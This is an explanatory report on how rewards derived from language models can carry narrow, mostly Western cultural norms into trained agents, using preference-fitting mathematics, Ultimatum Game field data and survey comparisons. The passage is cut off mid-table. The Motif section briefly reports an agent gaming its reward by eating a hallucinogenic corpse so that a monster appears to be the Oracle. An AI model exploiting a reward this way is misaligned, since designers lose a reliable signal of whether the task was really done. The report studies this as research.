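# Whose Norms Do Language-Model Rewards Carry? Cultural and Linguistic Narrowness in Reward-Trained Agents

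## How a language model comes to reward an agent

A language-model reward is a training score for an AI agent's behaviour that comes from a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Designers use these scores where they cannot define good behaviour in advance. The agent learns to do whatever scores well, so its behaviour comes to reflect what the language model has learned about what people want and find acceptable. That learning may represent people in general, or mostly educated people in a handful of rich, largely English-speaking countries.

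### Agent, policy and reward

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that stamps forms in a post office. The robot is an agent, a system that takes actions over time in an environment such as a post office, a website, a game or a home. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. In current systems, that rule is usually a neural network. The reward is a number the robot receives after it acts, such as 1 for every form stamped.

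In reinforcement learning the robot tries things out, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the ways things can turn out under that policy. Nothing else enters the target. If a customer at the counter is struggling with a form, the robot earns nothing by helping, and if helping takes time away from stamping, training pushes against it.

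The obvious fix, a second reward for treating customers acceptably, is hard to write. Stamps are easy to count, and many computer tasks are easy to score. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate screens by clicking and typing, describes the standard reward as 1 for a completed task and 0 for every other step. A program can often check completion from a page address or a database record, but it has no similar check for whether a customer was treated acceptably. A programmer would have to decide, for example, whether the robot should interrupt a customer who is making a mistake, or serve an old man before the people ahead of him in the queue. There are too many such cases to list, and customers in different countries might disagree about what the robot should do. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,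 calls it effectively impossible to capture complex human values in a single hand-written reward function.

A language model can avoid this problem. Its training text contains many descriptions of people queuing, helping, apologising and taking offence, and it can rate a new description without anyone writing down the rule.

### Three routes to a score

The most direct way to get a reward from a language model is to ask it about the agent's behaviour. After each episode of the robot's work, a small program turns the record into text, such as "a customer dropped her papers, and the robot went on stamping". Another program puts that text into a prompt with a description of the task, the designer's wish in words or examples, and a question about whether the robot's conduct met the wish. The language model acts as a judge, meaning that it rates behaviour from the prompt alone, without special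 training. It outputs "no", a third program converts the answer to 0, and the training algorithm treats that 0 like any other reward. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained negotiating agents this way in *Reward Design with Language Models*.

Newer versions replace the single question with a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to score against. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that work on such rewards has treated the choice of judge as an implementation detail, usually using one fixed model. When the criteria concern manners, this choice matters a lot, because one model's sense of what is acceptable then affects the score of every episode.

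A judge that answers yes or no can usually tell success from failure. But *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that combine shorter skills to complete long tasks, points out that direct scores are often too coarse to rank one situation against all the alternatives. Comparing two situations gives finer information. To use comparisons, designers collect many situations, repeatedly ask the language model which of two is better, and fit a small network whose scores reproduce the answers. The small network then supplies the reward at every step, and training no longer uses the language model.

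The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise preferences into scores. If the network with adjustable numbers $\phi$ gives situations $a$ and $b$ the scores $r_\phi(a)$ and $r_\phi(b)$, the formula sets the probability that $a$ wins the comparison at

$$P_\phi(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r_\phi(a)}}{e^{r_\phi(a)}+e^{r_\phi(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(a)-r_\phi(b))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training then minimises the loss

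$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(w,l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log P_\phi(w\succ l)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, $w$ the situation that won and $l$ the one that lost. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and pushes hardest where the current scores have the pair the wrong way round.

The probabilities in this formula depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so no particular score means "acceptable". The formula also gives each situation a single score and has no term for who made the comparison. If two groups of people disagree about a pair and each makes half the comparisons, the network can only learn a gap of about zero.

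The third route uses the same mathematics, with people's judgments in place of the language model's answers. It starts from a base model, a language model fresh from its training on text. Engineers change its output from the next word to a single number, then train it into a reward model on preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses a rater preferred. According to Lambert, a rater usually sees two responses and marks on a scale, often of five or eight points, which is better and by how much, and developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice before training. The preferred response need not be good, only better than the other in the rater's view. The trained reward model can score an agent's messages or a written account of its actions.

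### Motif, an early example

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, built the best-known early reward of the second kind. They used NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every play-through and in which careless players die quickly. The game prints a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20% of screens. The researchers collected messages that an ordinary learning agent encountered at different stages of its training, formed 500,000 pairs, and gave them to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They prompted the model to summarize its knowledge of NetHack, analyze the two messages, and then choose the better one or neither. When it chose neither, they added a term to the loss that is smallest when the two messages have equal scores.

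Before using the scores, the researchers set the lower half to zero to remove noise. They divided each remaining score by the cube of the number of times its message had already appeared in the episode, so that the agent could not keep collecting reward by opening and closing the same door. They trained some agents on this reward alone and others on a weighted sum of it and the game's reward. The agents trained on this reward alone ended with a higher game score than agents trained to maximise that score.

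Klissarov and colleagues called the resulting behaviour "human-aligned" in a fairly modest sense. The agent explored, fought to gain experience and stayed alive, as a human player would, while the agent trained on the score rushed down into danger. The two also differed in how they treated the pet that accompanies the player from the start of the game. Killing the pet earns points, and the agent trained on the score did so 99.4% of the time. The agent trained on the language-model reward did so 33.4% of the time, though with a spread of 25 percentage points. The researchers counted this as alignment because killing the pet is not intuitive for most humans, which is their own judgment but a plausible one. Part of the reason the agent still killed the pet in a third of games may be that low scores were set to zero, so the reward could not penalize anything. A message about kicking the kitten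 earned nothing, the same as any dull message in the lower half of scores.

The reward's human-like preferences were also easy to remove. When the researchers changed the prompt to favour combat, the new reward began to encourage attacks on the pet. When they combined the original reward with the game's reward for finding a character called the Oracle, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, largely by eating a hallucinogenic corpse and waiting until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The method appears in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) for this trick, among other anecdotes of machine learning going wrong.

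Later work has moved beyond Motif. *MaestroMotif* (2024) used the newer Llama 3.1 and a separate reward for each skill, and *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) learned the reward while the agent played. By 2026, Hu and colleagues listed judges, learned rewards and rule-based checks as the regular sources of reward for screen-using agents. Motif still illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it is poor evidence about culture because its dungeon game involves few customs on which societies differ.

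### Whose prior?

The Motif agent drew on a human prior, meaning the assumptions about what people do, want and approve of that a model has absorbed from human text and ratings. The idea was popular before anyone asked much about where the prior came from. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) proposed language models as models of culture and hoped that agents immersed in human language would learn "our cultural norms, values, customs", a phrase that doesn't specify whose norms are meant.

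Al Nahian and colleagues were more careful about whose norms they used. They rewarded agents for following social norms, a society's shared judgments about how acceptable a behaviour is in a given situation, and took those norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which one boy always misbehaves and the other never does. They described Gallant as an exemplary child of Western society at the time of the comics, and said that such norms hold only for a subset of humans. Their prior was narrow, but they identified whose norms it contained, whereas a large language model's prior draws on far more text without identifying whose norms that text carries.

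The usual name for the suspected narrowness, WEIRD, comes from psychology. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, coined it for societies that are Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. They cited a count showing that 96% of subjects in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Reviewing comparative experiments, including work on fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, they found that these subjects were frequent outliers. Some of the difference may come from the experiments, which WEIRD researchers mostly designed with WEIRD subjects in mind. They concluded that nobody can tell from such a sample what humans have in common, not that humans have little in common. The idea that language models are also WEIRD is a hypothesis with some support.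 Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, again found models clustering near Western, English-speaking positions, but warned that noise and question wording often make the results hard to interpret.

Narrowness can come from the pretraining text. If a model is trained on far more English than Yoruba, its training text probably includes far more descriptions of what English speakers consider rude than of what Yoruba speakers do, and every reward built on that model starts with this imbalance.

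Cultural narrowness can enter through the raters. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them, so outsiders mostly cannot find out who the raters were. Teams that skip human data often use feedback from another model or a ready-made reward model, which may carry the preferences of other raters. The same applies to the other two routes. For example, Meta had already tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on human preferences before the model compared any NetHack messages.

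The last way norms can enter the reward is through the prompt's language and wording. Klissarov and colleagues tested a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning. It made no significant difference to the game score, but on the Oracle task the agent stopped using the hallucination trick and learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. Since a paraphrase within English had this effect, a translation or a designer's own idea of what "polite" covers could plausibly matter at least as much.

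### Countries and languages as stand-ins

Testing any of this requires a way to measure culture. According to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), language researchers define culture inconsistently, most often as the artefacts and practices that a social group shares. In practice, they mostly use country or language as a convenient proxy for the group. Of the 90 papers surveyed in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), 37 used a region, 35 used a language and 17 used both.

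The substitution can be crude. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) counted a model that answered in English with no assigned nationality as American because its developers were American. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) was more careful and chose countries whose languages are largely exclusive to them. This makes it easy to match prompts to countries, but it works much better for Japan than for countries that share Spanish or Arabic.

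An English prompt may come from Lagos, Mumbai or Leeds, so its language does not identify the writer's culture. A national average hides differences of region, religion, class and age, and may not match any actual household. It also hides differences in education, the E in WEIRD. Henrich and colleagues compared university-educated Americans with other Americans, but a study that scores models by country cannot show whether a model resembles Americans in general or only American graduates. A model may also do badly in Indonesian because it reads the language poorly, rather than because of its norms.

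With those limits, the suspicion is that the language model's prior leans towards certain societies, that the reward made from it leans the same way, and that the agent trained on that reward then acts on those norms among people who have others. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A model might answer a values survey much as an American would and still give a verdict that people in Jakarta would share when asked which of two robots treated a customer better. A skewed reward might have no effect on an agent's conduct if the skew concerns situations the agent never meets, or training might turn a slight lean into a fixed habit, because the agent learns to do whatever scores highest. Giving a chatbot a questionnaire is easier than training an agent and watching it among particular people, so there is probably less evidence for the later claims.

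## What optimisation does to a reward learned from some people and applied to others

Simple arithmetic shows roughly when training will turn a slight bias in a reward into a fixed behaviour. The calculations below are illustrations. The first two use invented numbers, and the last uses offers that people made for real money.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose an old man joins the back of the queue in the post office. The robot can keep to the order of the queue (act A) or serve him first (act B), and developers ask many raters which is better. Of these raters, 80% come from a group whose members prefer A with probability 0.7, and 20% come from a group whose members prefer A with probability 0.2. The share of comparisons that A wins is

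$$0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.2=0.60$$

A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula then scores A higher than B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of raters doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 0.60 share more precise. A policy that maximises this reward picks A every time, because any lead is enough. Members of the smaller group therefore never get B, though they prefer it four times in five. The robot does what the person in front of it would prefer 60% of the time. A robot that could tell the groups apart, and did A for the larger group and B for the smaller, would do so 72% of the time.

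The outcome depends heavily on which raters are recruited. If the larger group made up less than 60% of the raters, B would win most comparisons and the robot would always serve the old man first. If the smaller group supplied no raters, A would win 70% of comparisons, and the data would contain no sign that A is usually the wrong choice elsewhere.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's culture. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

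Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the robot can also fetch the old man a chair (act C), which closes the counter for a few minutes. Of the raters, 60% want the queue to move and rank the acts A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B. But A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted reward therefore ranks B, the minority's first choice, highest, and does so only because C was included. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference". The score also reflects how developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they used.

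*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions a later result that seems to contradict this example. According to that result, training does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the "majority" for each pair is then presumably whatever that one person chose, so the result offers little protection to a group that developers rarely ask.

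Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most of these users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that reading about the grant makes the advice one point less useful for 80% of students and ten points more useful for the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 points on average, yet 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. They proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They also warned that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since it favours whoever has the most extreme ones.

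They did find that the fitted reward ranks the options correctly if people's departures from the average are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for each. Raters' careless mistakes might meet these conditions. Cultural differences probably don't, because two groups can disagree about queueing and agree completely about theft.

The same researchers tested pooling on real preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then used reward models to score pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness data did so in 3.7%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. These raters differed in their instructions rather than their culture, but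 an ordinary reward model can't separate the two causes. A modified version, which outputs a spread of scores for each response, did detect the mixture. The responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in its scores on the separate datasets, but only 53% on the combined one. Developers can use this kind of check to detect disagreement, but not to identify who disagrees.

### How much pooling can cost, and a partial remedy

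Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a single fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user". In the queue example this user prefers A 60% of the time and belongs to neither group. To measure the damage, they define distortion as the best average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. They assume that each person compares options by a Bradley–Terry rule of their own, with a number $c$ for how reliably choices follow utilities. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

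$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

for some population. When $c$ is 5, people with the strongest possible preference choose accordingly 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. So even with quite reliable raters, there are populations for whom the trained policy delivers only 40% of the usefulness it could have.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward model built from people's preferences, does worse. For large $c$, its distortion is at least about twice this bound, and it can grow exponentially when training must keep the policy close to its starting point. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, reaches the bound. These are worst cases, and distortion is probably lower in most real populations.

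A policy can do better if it takes the user's group as input. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally common types of user with opposite tastes. Any fixed policy gives them half the possible utility on average, while a policy that takes each user's type as input can give everyone their favourite. Their training method extends the best guarantee for the whole population to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The loss nearly vanishes for a group whose members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group fell from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08.

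However, developers have to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. Smaller groups also need more data. A group with 1% of users needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total as one with 20%. An unlisted cultural minority gets no guarantee of its own. This is a realistic worry, because *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting among annotators already under-represents some sociodemographic groups.

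### How training enlarges a lead

In the queue example, 60% support for A became 100% of the robot's conduct because nothing held the policy back. When developers train a language model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, meaning the model's behaviour before this stage of training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, state the solution to this penalised problem:

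$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $y$ is an act, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward affects those probabilities, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose the base policy picks the locally preferred act 60% of the time, and the reward favours the other act by 1. The other act's new share is

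$$\frac{0.4\,e^{\beta}}{0.4\,e^{\beta}+0.6}$$

which is 64% when $\beta=1$ and 93% when $\beta=3$. A lead of 1 is not extreme, since it corresponds to raters choosing that act about 73% of the time. So an agent that mostly followed local custom can end up almost always breaking it, on the strength of a preference that a quarter of the raters didn't share.

The starting point matters a lot, as the same calculation shows for other base policies:

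| Other act's share before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 40% | 64% | 93% |
| 60% | 80% | 97% |

If the base policy almost never does the wrong thing, a moderately skewed reward changes it little. This protection is weaker when the base policy already leans the same way as the reward. That could easily happen if developers build both from related language models, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from the models they start from.

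Applying this formula to the pooled reward, which gave A a lead of 0.41, multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{\beta}$. From an even start, $\beta=1$ produces A 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. At $\beta=3$, A appears 77% of the time, which is more one-sided than even the group that likes A, and at $\beta=10$ it appears 98% of the time. The formula describes a perfect optimiser making a single choice, and experiments are needed to measure how far real training shifts the output in this way.

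### GPT-3 decides which offers to refuse

An agent trained from scratch has no base policy to protect it. Kwon and colleagues trained such an agent to play the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment on fairness. One player, the Proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the Responder. If the Responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people refuse offers they find insulting.

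The agent played the Responder, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, decided whether each of the agent's responses deserved a reward. The researchers invented several users for the agent to serve. Some refused any offer below 30% of the money, and others refused any below 60%. Some set the limit at \$10 or \$100 instead, and one refused everything except exactly half. GPT-3 had to infer each user's unstated rule from a prompt containing either ten labelled examples or a single example with a short explanation.

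Averaged over the objectives, GPT-3 labelled 91% of cases correctly, and the trained agents acted correctly in 90%. A small network trained on the same examples managed 67% on both measures. With ten examples the two methods did about equally well, so GPT-3's advantage was that it needed only one. Without the explanation, labelling accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and the agents' accuracy by about 29. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, which is now very old. But accuracy here means agreement with the rule the researchers had in mind, so even a perfect score would not show whether the people on the other side of the bargain share that rule.

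### The same rule in two societies

Joseph Henrich, later one of the psychologists behind the WEIRD label, played the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and fish in the Peruvian Amazon, and got results unlike any from university students. A team of field researchers then took the game to other small-scale societies. *“Economic Man” in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from 564 pairs of players in 15 societies. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum usually worth a day's local wages or more.

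Students in industrial societies typically offer 40% to 45% on average, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Across the 15 societies, average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. The Machiguenga had the lowest average. More than three quarters of their 21 offers were below 30%, and Responders refused only one. The Aché of Paraguay, who share meat widely, offered 48% on average and refused none of 51 offers.

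Suppose an agent with the 30% rule takes the Responder's place. Among the Machiguenga, it refuses at least 16 of the 21 offers. *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations* (Henrich and Smith, 2004) reports that no Machiguenga offered more than half, so the remaining offers, five at most, bring in no more than $5\times 50\%/21$, or about 12% of the money per game. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports that 94% of Aché offers were above 40%. The agent could therefore refuse only about three of them, each worth less than 30%, and would lose less than 2% of the money.

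| | Machiguenga | Aché |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, and so the income from accepting everything | 26% | 48% |
| Offers that local players refused | 1 of 21 | 0 of 51 |
| Offers that the 30% rule refuses | at least 16 | about 3 at most |
| Income under the 30% rule | at most 12% | about 46% or more |

Among the Machiguenga, the rule costs the agent's user more than half of the available income. It also leaves the Proposers with nothing in at least 16 games, although their neighbours accepted all but one of the offers in those games. The 60% rule would be worse, since it would refuse every Machiguenga offer.

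The calculation holds the offers fixed, which is reasonable for a game that strangers play once. If Proposers learned about the agent and all raised their offers to 30%, the agent would earn 30%, slightly more than it would by accepting every offer. That gain would come from imposing the rule's standard of fairness on the local people.

The human data have limits too. Twenty-one pairs is a small sample, and Henrich excluded several Machiguenga who could not follow the game after half an hour of explanation. The researcher working with the Aché explained the game by comparing it to how they divide the fat of a hunted animal, which may have encouraged sharing. But Henrich also ran nearly the same game with graduate students in Los Angeles, matching the stakes to local wages, and they offered 48%. Differences in procedure seem unlikely to explain the gap of 22 percentage points between the students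 and the Machiguenga.

Offers in these experiments don't split between the West and everyone else, either. Average offers in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Yogyakarta in Indonesia were all about 44% or 45%, so the 30% rule would probably cost little in any of them. In the 2001 analysis, how much people in a society relied on markets and how much they gained by cooperating jointly explained 68% of the variation in average offers between groups. So in this game, a reward learned from American students might work fairly well for people in an Indonesian city but fail in a village in the Amazon.

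### When a narrow reward does no harm

Machiguenga and Aché Responders behaved almost identically, accepting nearly every offer. The 30% rule was equally foreign to both groups, but it cost a lot of money among the Machiguenga and very little among the Aché, because Aché Proposers rarely made offers where the rule mattered. The harm from a narrow reward therefore depends on the situations the agent meets as well as on how much the two sets of norms differ.

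A sufficient condition for no harm is that the reward and the local people rank the available acts alike. If $r$ is the reward and $u$ is how good an act is in local eyes, then in every situation the agent meets,

$$r(a)>r(b)\iff u(a)>u(b)\quad\text{for all available acts }a,b$$

If a customer drops her papers, the robot can help her, ignore her or drive over them, and people nearly everywhere would rank these acts in the same order. When the raters and local people agree on the ranking, a policy that maximises $r$ also picks what local people like best, so a reward learned entirely from Americans would do fine for this choice. With a penalty for leaving the base policy, the agent may not reach the best act, but training can only improve its average conduct by local standards, whatever the penalty weight $\beta$.

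A pure maximiser always takes the top-ranked option, so a reward learned from one society works for another if both rank the same option first, even if they disagree about the rest. When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking must also cover risky acts. Two societies might both prefer a quick greeting to a slow one and dislike giving offence, yet disagree about how much risk of offence a quick greeting is worth.

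### "Be fair" and "refuse less than 30%"

Designers often give a judge a general word instead of a rule. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) shows how differently people can apply a word like "fair". Many of the Los Angeles players said they offered half "to be fair", while most Machiguenga considered an offer of 15% quite fair. The few Machiguenga who offered half also called it fair, and they were the ones with the most exposure to Westerners, especially missionaries. People often struggled to explain themselves in the interviews, so these reports are weaker evidence than the offers.

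One way to describe the difference between a word and a rule is to treat the judge as guessing which rule $\theta$ the designer has in mind:

$$P(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

This is an idealisation, since language models need not work this way. The term $P(\theta)$ is the human prior, which here means how strongly the model's training makes it expect each rule. A designer with any other rule in mind would almost never write "refuse offers below 30%", so that prompt identifies the rule and the prior has no effect. But a designer who thinks 15% is fair and one who thinks only half is fair could both write "be fair". That prompt favours neither rule, so the model's choice between them depends on the prior.

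Kwon and colleagues did not compare these two prompts, but their results fit the account. A single example in which the agent rightly refuses 10% is consistent with a limit of 15%, 30% or 60%, which is probably why accuracy fell so far without the explanation. In another experiment, they gave GPT-3 four possible outcomes of a simple two-player game and asked which satisfied a well-known concept, without defining it. GPT-3 defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly. Its definition of Rawlsian fairness, which favours the outcome that is best for the worst-off player, was only partly right, but they still used its labels as the reward.

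Even when people agree on what is fair, that may not settle how to respond to an unfair offer. Henrich and Smith found that Mapuche farmers in Chile thought low offers unfair and felt frustrated by them, but nearly always accepted. A judge could describe Mapuche opinion perfectly and still, by rewarding the agent for refusing unfair offers, train it to refuse offers that Mapuche Responders usually accept.

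An explicit rule avoids these problems by replacing the model's norms with the designer's. The designer's norms may be just as narrow, but anyone can read them in the prompt. Designers can also use examples from the people concerned. In a pilot study by Kwon and colleagues, ten people each chose a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "stubborn", then labelled three sample negotiations and explained their labels. They later rated agents trained on their examples 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the opposite labels.

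Some norms are hard to write as a rule. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below it, a pattern that no minimum acceptable offer can reproduce. Henrich and colleagues trace this to local gift-giving, where accepting a large gift makes the receiver subordinate and creates a debt the giver can call in at any time. An agent with the 30% rule would accept the generous offers and, by local standards, put its user in debt. A designer who had never heard of this custom could not write a rule for it, but a language model trained on enough ethnography might follow the custom if the prompt named the place.

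## Comparisons of model answers with surveys of people in many societies

A language model can follow a local custom only if it has learned something about it, and if the prompt doesn't name a place, the model has to default to one. Researchers study both problems by asking models survey questions and comparing the answers with those of people in many countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that use standardised surveys this way. These studies measure language models rather than rewards or agents, but they provide much of the evidence for a Western prior.

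### Value surveys

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue, Henrich and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The questions covered subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question, to get a sample about as large as one country's in the survey.

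For each nation, they correlated people's average answers with GPT's. They then compared these similarity scores with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations with data, the correlation was −.70 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation), so GPT tended to resemble people less the further their culture was from America's. In a separate analysis, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Britain and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

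A country's similarity to GPT also rose with its national income and with its score on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation was .85 for both. The data therefore fit the claim that GPT resembles people in rich countries at least as well as the claim that it resembles Americans. On some dimensions, GPT was an outlier relative to all the nations.

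Atari and colleagues added a task closer to a human prior, asking GPT how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". People in WEIRD societies tend to answer with personal traits, while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. GPT gave traits as the average person's answers, although most people don't live in WEIRD societies.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) examines whether naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to those of people who live there. The researchers eventually tested five GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o of May 2024, on ten survey questions that political scientists use to map the world's cultures. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such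 as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The researchers first told each model to answer as an "average human being" (in ten synonymous wordings for every model except GPT-3), and then as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from the survey data from 2.42 to 1.57 units and improved the match for 71% of countries. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

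All five models leaned similarly towards self-expression, but they varied on the secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training added human feedback, was much more secular than GPT-3. Tao and colleagues suggest that the feedback may have caused the shift. This is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the later models.

The general pattern also appears outside OpenAI's models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the method on models whose weights anyone can download. It again found that answers were systematically skewed under generic prompts and improved for many countries when the prompt named the country.

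### A survey of everyday manners

The Global Study of Everyday Norms is closer to what a post office robot needs to know than surveys of opinions about divorce or God. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report it in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating, flirting and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated a random selection of these scenarios from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate".

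Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but they were stricter about behaviour that bothers others in a particular situation. A model that had learned only that Western countries are more relaxed would therefore get some of these norms backwards.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used this survey to test four models. For each society and scenario, they asked the model five times to estimate the average rating that people there would give, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They first tested OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote down two predictions based on its results, and then tested the predictions on GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

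Other studies gave reason to expect good results, but a model can predict American norms very well and still fail to predict how Peruvian ones differ. Earlier, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) had found that GPT-4.5 predicted the average rating of 555 everyday scenarios better than every human participant did. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), compared six models with 320 people on American norms and also found the models clearly more accurate than the average person.

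### Compression and correlation

Two separate things can go wrong when a model estimates differences between societies. It can make the differences too small, or it can get wrong which societies are stricter. Eriksson and colleagues measured the size of the differences with a ratio, computed separately for each scenario:

$$\text{compression}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies}}{\text{standard deviation of the survey averages across societies}}$$

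The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. A compression of 1 means the model's estimates vary across societies as much as the survey averages do, and a value below 1 means they vary less, making the societies look too alike. The researchers also correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies to check whether the model correctly identified which societies are stricter.

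The following invented numbers show the difference for one scenario, such as eating on a bus, in five societies:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Compression | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | .3 |

Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but halves every difference between them, so someone who knew this could double the differences to recover the true ones. Rescaling cannot correct Model 2, because it places society E, the most permissive, among the stricter ones.

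The real models were like Model 2:

| | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
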